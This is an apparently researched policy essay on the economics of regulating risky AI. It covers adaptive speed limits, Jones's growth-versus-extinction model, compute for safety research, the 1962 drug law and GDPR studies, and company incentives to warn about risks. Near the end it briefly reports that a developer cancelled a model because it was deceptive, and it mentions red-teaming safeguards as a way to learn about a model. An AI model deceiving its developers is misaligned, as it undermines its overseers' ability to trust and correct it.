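In one economic model, an "adaptive speed limit" provably gives the regulator the best guaranteed result when it does not know how the company learns or exactly what the company wants. The regulator caps how far the technology may spread by each date and changes the later caps as evidence arrives. If the company goes slower than the cap, it does so to keep its options open in case of bad news, which also benefits society. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is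 also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

A staged release with published conditions for each stage would come close to this policy. Project Glasswing's expansion from about 50 organisations to about 200 was partly like this. The June order cut off people who already had the model, without clear conditions for restoring access. The theory fits open-weight models best, since hosted models can be withdrawn. It also covers only a single company with no competitors.

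### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but might be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some industries cannot switch back to the old technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so the best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

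An industry should switch when the extra output it would get now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely people think a disaster is, how soon it would arrive, the chance that the industry couldn't switch back, and the value of everything lost afterwards.

Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the industries using the technology would then be unable to switch back, and damage would range from one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent.

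A faster-growing technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is large, because the harm it does if it goes wrong grows with its capabilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. But if the harm in an industry is smaller than the output it gets from the technology, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

However, this economic model gives little support for a 30-day delay. People in it learn only from the passage of time, and with the numbers above, a month without a disaster lowers the estimated chance from 20 percent to 19.9 percent. After 20 years without one, it is still about 8 percent. A delay of weeks makes sense only if people use it to learn much faster, by attacking the AI model's safeguards or examining its behaviour.

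Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn nothing extra from using the technology more widely, that society is indifferent to risk, and that nobody can choose how people use the technology. They acknowledge that faster adoption can be best if regulation or other factors can prevent misuse. This exception matters a great deal for an AI model with good filters.

In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage to others would correct this, but officials would need to know the damage in each industry. A simpler remedy is a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk industries use the technology freely while high-risk ones wait. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, under their assumptions, some policy of this kind is always better than no regulation. Fable 5's filters were a similar compromise because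 they blocked only certain high-risk questions.

### Growth against extinction

An economy can recover from a $50 billion cyberattack. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a larger gamble, in which AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might also kill everyone.

Jones's simplest model compares the 10 percent gain in consumption from a year of rapid growth with the chance of extinction that comes with it. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If each year of using AI adds a 1 percent chance of extinction, the expected loss is therefore 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent and society should not use AI at all.

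At the lower risk, society should stop using AI at some point because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The best time to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster (a risk aversion of 2), they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

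A second model asks what one-time risk of extinction is worth accepting in return for AI's benefits.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Immediate infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If risk aversion is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because wealth can make people only so much better off. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because people value the added years in the same way as the years that extinction would take from them. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Critics of delay can therefore make a better case from medical progress than from economic growth.

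Jones does not choose among these answers and notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. Permanently losing a month of 10 percent annual growth would lower consumption by about 0.8 percent. By his value of life, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.14 percentage points. It is doubtful that holding back a single model for a month could reduce the risk that much while other companies keep developing theirs.

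Results of this kind are sensitive to details. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, which adds the choice of a pause to Jones's model, was corrected in August 2025 because a coding error had produced wrong answers. In the corrected results, some pauses are worthwhile after all.

### Who gives up computing power

Unlike these models, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) separates customers' use of AI from the research that produces the next version, so it is useful for comparing limits on release with limits on development. In its model, a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Extra safety research must take computing power from one of the other two.

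Taking computing power from customers for safety research leaves the dates of future models unchanged. If the computing power comes from capability research instead, those models are delayed, which gives safety work more time but also exposes people to the danger at each stage for longer. In the main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal service. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Gan describes the results as a scenario built on judgements about risk, not as forecasts.

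In this model, withholding a product from customers reduces the danger only because the computing power this frees goes to safety research. Using that computing power to train the product's successor would not reduce the danger and might bring it closer. A government order that only restricts sales does not determine how the company uses the computing power.

Whether slowing capability research or cutting customers' service harms customers less depends on how much computing power they would gain once the research is finished. According to Gan, one frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, slowing research harms customers less, which supports Amodei's choice of delaying training over an order that takes existing models off sale. However, Gan considers only one laboratory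 and represents competition from rivals only through a 12-month limit on any delay.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a critic of the June order, made a general case against precaution in the book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies and businesses by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show a serious harm. In Thierer's view, policy based on imagined worst cases will prevent many of the best outcomes, and society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, competition, education and changes in habits.

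In the rule above, Thierer thinks that officials overestimate p and underestimate c, because they can easily picture a disaster but nobody can list the products that people would have invented with a technology they never received. He also thinks that L falls as people live with a technology and learn to cope with it. His argument is persuasive for small, frequent and reversible harms, because people can learn from them. It is much less persuasive for a one-time catastrophe, and Thierer himself allows for precaution against some grave and irreversible harms.

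The formal models mostly assume the benefits that Thierer worries about losing. Studies of past regulation are a better test of how much rules reduce innovation.

### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show that it was safe, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a limited time to object. After thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, Congress also required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA control over tests on people, and removed the time limit.

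Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs the 1962 change in drug law prevented. He used figures from 1948 to 1962 to predict the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. His equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only about 16.

Fewer drugs might still have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs of this in the market. If doctors had been prescribing many worthless drugs before 1962, they should have stopped as they gained experience with them, but sales of pre-1962 drugs held up well four years after launch. He concluded that the loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions.

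Some of his evidence was more favorable to the law. He classified new drugs using the American Medical Association's evaluations, counting a drug as doubtful if it might not work or offered no advantage over a cheaper one. Of 80 drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962, 16 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 introduced between 1964 and 1970. But he found that the money saved by having fewer doubtful drugs was far smaller than the value of the good drugs that never appeared.

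Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the law for the entire shortfall. Researchers might have already found the easiest drugs, thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and better science had made safety tests more expensive. To separate these other causes from the law, they compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of a drug's effectiveness until 1971.

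From 1960–61 to 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Because Britain also saw a fall, much of the American decline would probably have happened without the American law. After adjusting for this, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that the law had multiplied the research cost per new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. Britain was an imperfect comparison because it began reviewing drug safety in 1963 and its companies also developed drugs for the American market. Both facts make the estimate more likely to be too low than too high.

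*Peltzman Revisited* examines two recent cases. After the government made it easier to bring generic drugs to market in 2017, more manufacturers entered and prices fell. This discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost. According to the paper, faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Delay can therefore do enormous harm in an emergency. This matters for network defenders who need a model when attackers already have one.

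### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limited what companies could do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47 percent.

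The number of successful new apps, those that reached 100,000 installations within a year, fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, because nobody could tell in advance which ones would succeed. This is good evidence for Thierer's point about products that people never see. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower number of new apps would eventually reduce the value consumers got from the market by 32 percent, but they did not put a value on the privacy that users gained.

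In an October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers support the claim that the law itself changed behaviour, although one in seven developers removing an app is much less dramatic than a third of all apps disappearing.

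The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had no comparison group of apps not covered by the GDPR, which applied to any app with European users, wherever the developer was based. Apple's store was subject to the same law and had no comparable drop in 2018. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps around then, so some of the estimated effect probably came from those removals rather than the GDPR.

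### What carries over to AI

Both cases show that regulation can prevent valuable products without anyone noticing which ones. A simple before-and-after comparison can easily exaggerate the damage, though. Comparisons with Britain's drug figures and Apple's app figures each suggest that something other than the law caused part of the decline. Anyone who blames a future slowdown in AI on the June order will need a similar comparison.

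The figures from drug regulation can't be applied directly to AI. The 1962 law lengthened the FDA's average review from about 7 months to 27, while the June 2026 order on voluntary testing allows the government up to 30 days. The order also doesn't require companies to prove that a model is useful, which makes it closer to American drug law before 1962, when officials reviewed safety under a deadline. The lesson from Peltzman and later researchers is that review becomes burdensome when officials have no time limit and can keep asking for more proof. GPT-5.6's preview had no fixed end date, and later reviews could also become open-ended if the government ignored its own limit.

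The drug study also depends on customers learning from experience. Patients can stop taking a medicine that does not work, so ineffective drugs gradually disappear from the market. If an attacker uses a model to rob a bank, the victims are not the model's customers and cannot protect themselves by choosing a different one. Peltzman's reasons for trusting the market therefore apply to a model that gives bad answers, but not to one that helps criminals. He also left drug safety out of his estimate, while the AI reviews exist only to address safety.

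The app study is more relevant to small businesses that build on AI than to the laboratories. Rules with a fixed cost drive out companies with little revenue, while a few hundred hours of paperwork would hardly affect Anthropic or OpenAI. But a start-up such as Legion, which depended on one company's model, could fail because of a restriction that its supplier could survive. Epoch AI's count of new models after June would not reflect that loss.

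Regulation can take years to affect innovation. Grabowski and colleagues assumed in their main calculations that a drug reached the market five years after the research spending behind it. AI develops much faster, but investors' and scientists' decisions in late 2026 about whether to enter the field will affect models in 2027 and later. So the steady pace of AI progress in the months after June does not rule out a delayed effect.

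### Whether companies will warn less

If only companies that disclose risks can expect restrictions, companies have a reason to keep quiet. They might describe a model's abilities in milder terms, tell officials privately without informing the public, or avoid running tests that would reveal a problem. Avoiding tests is especially harmful because then nobody knows about the danger.

This problem also arises with other technologies. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes that the people best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, so they have little reason to report their beliefs truthfully. It proposes a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict limit on the amount of experimentation. Since neither depends on what a company reports, the company gains nothing by hiding evidence of harm.

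Suppose a warning raises the chance of a shutdown by 20 percentage points, and a shutdown would cost the company $500 million. The warning costs $100 million on average, and a company that expects less than that in return will stay silent. But if outside testers have a 50 percent chance of finding the danger anyway, and a company caught hiding it would lose $300 million in fines and lost business, silence costs $150 million on average and the company does better by speaking up.

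This is why outside testing addresses the problem better than appeals to honesty. It makes silence riskier for a company, and the company loses less by giving a warning because officials will probably find out either way. The tests have to cover unreleased models, since some of the worst behaviour in 2026 happened inside OpenAI. The testers must also be independent enough that the company cannot punish them for reporting bad news.

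Mandatory disclosure is another response, and three US states have passed laws requiring some of it. If every developer must report the same facts about its models, candid developers no longer stand out. But a duty to report what a company knows can discourage it from looking for problems, so the law also has to require certain tests. Whistleblower protections help when managers prefer not to hear the results.

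Officials could also promise to judge every model by the same measured abilities, whatever its maker has said about it. Sacks did the reverse in June by using Anthropic's own warnings against it. This promise would be better than one that a company's own warning will never be grounds for a restriction, which would encourage candour but make many warnings useless, since the point of telling the government about a danger is usually to let it respond.

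The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic gave the most prominent warning and received the harshest restriction, which other developers almost certainly noticed. But OpenAI described GPT-5.6 in calmer terms and officials still restricted it, so a milder description offered limited protection.

Companies also kept disclosing problems after June, so fear of restriction did not keep them silent in at least some cases. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence of voluntary disclosure, because the victim had detected the attack. Its explanation for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the company could have withheld the model without telling anyone that the model was deceptive. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that outsiders might not have found for some time.

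Withheld warnings leave no public record, so these examples cannot show how many there were. The incentive also affects outsiders. Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic, which had to take its two newest models offline after Amazon's researchers reported a flaw in Fable 5. Another investor that finds a flaw might now tell only the developer, while a competitor might be more eager to tell the government. Comparing what developers publish about their models with what independent testers find, before and after June, would show whether companies have become less candid.
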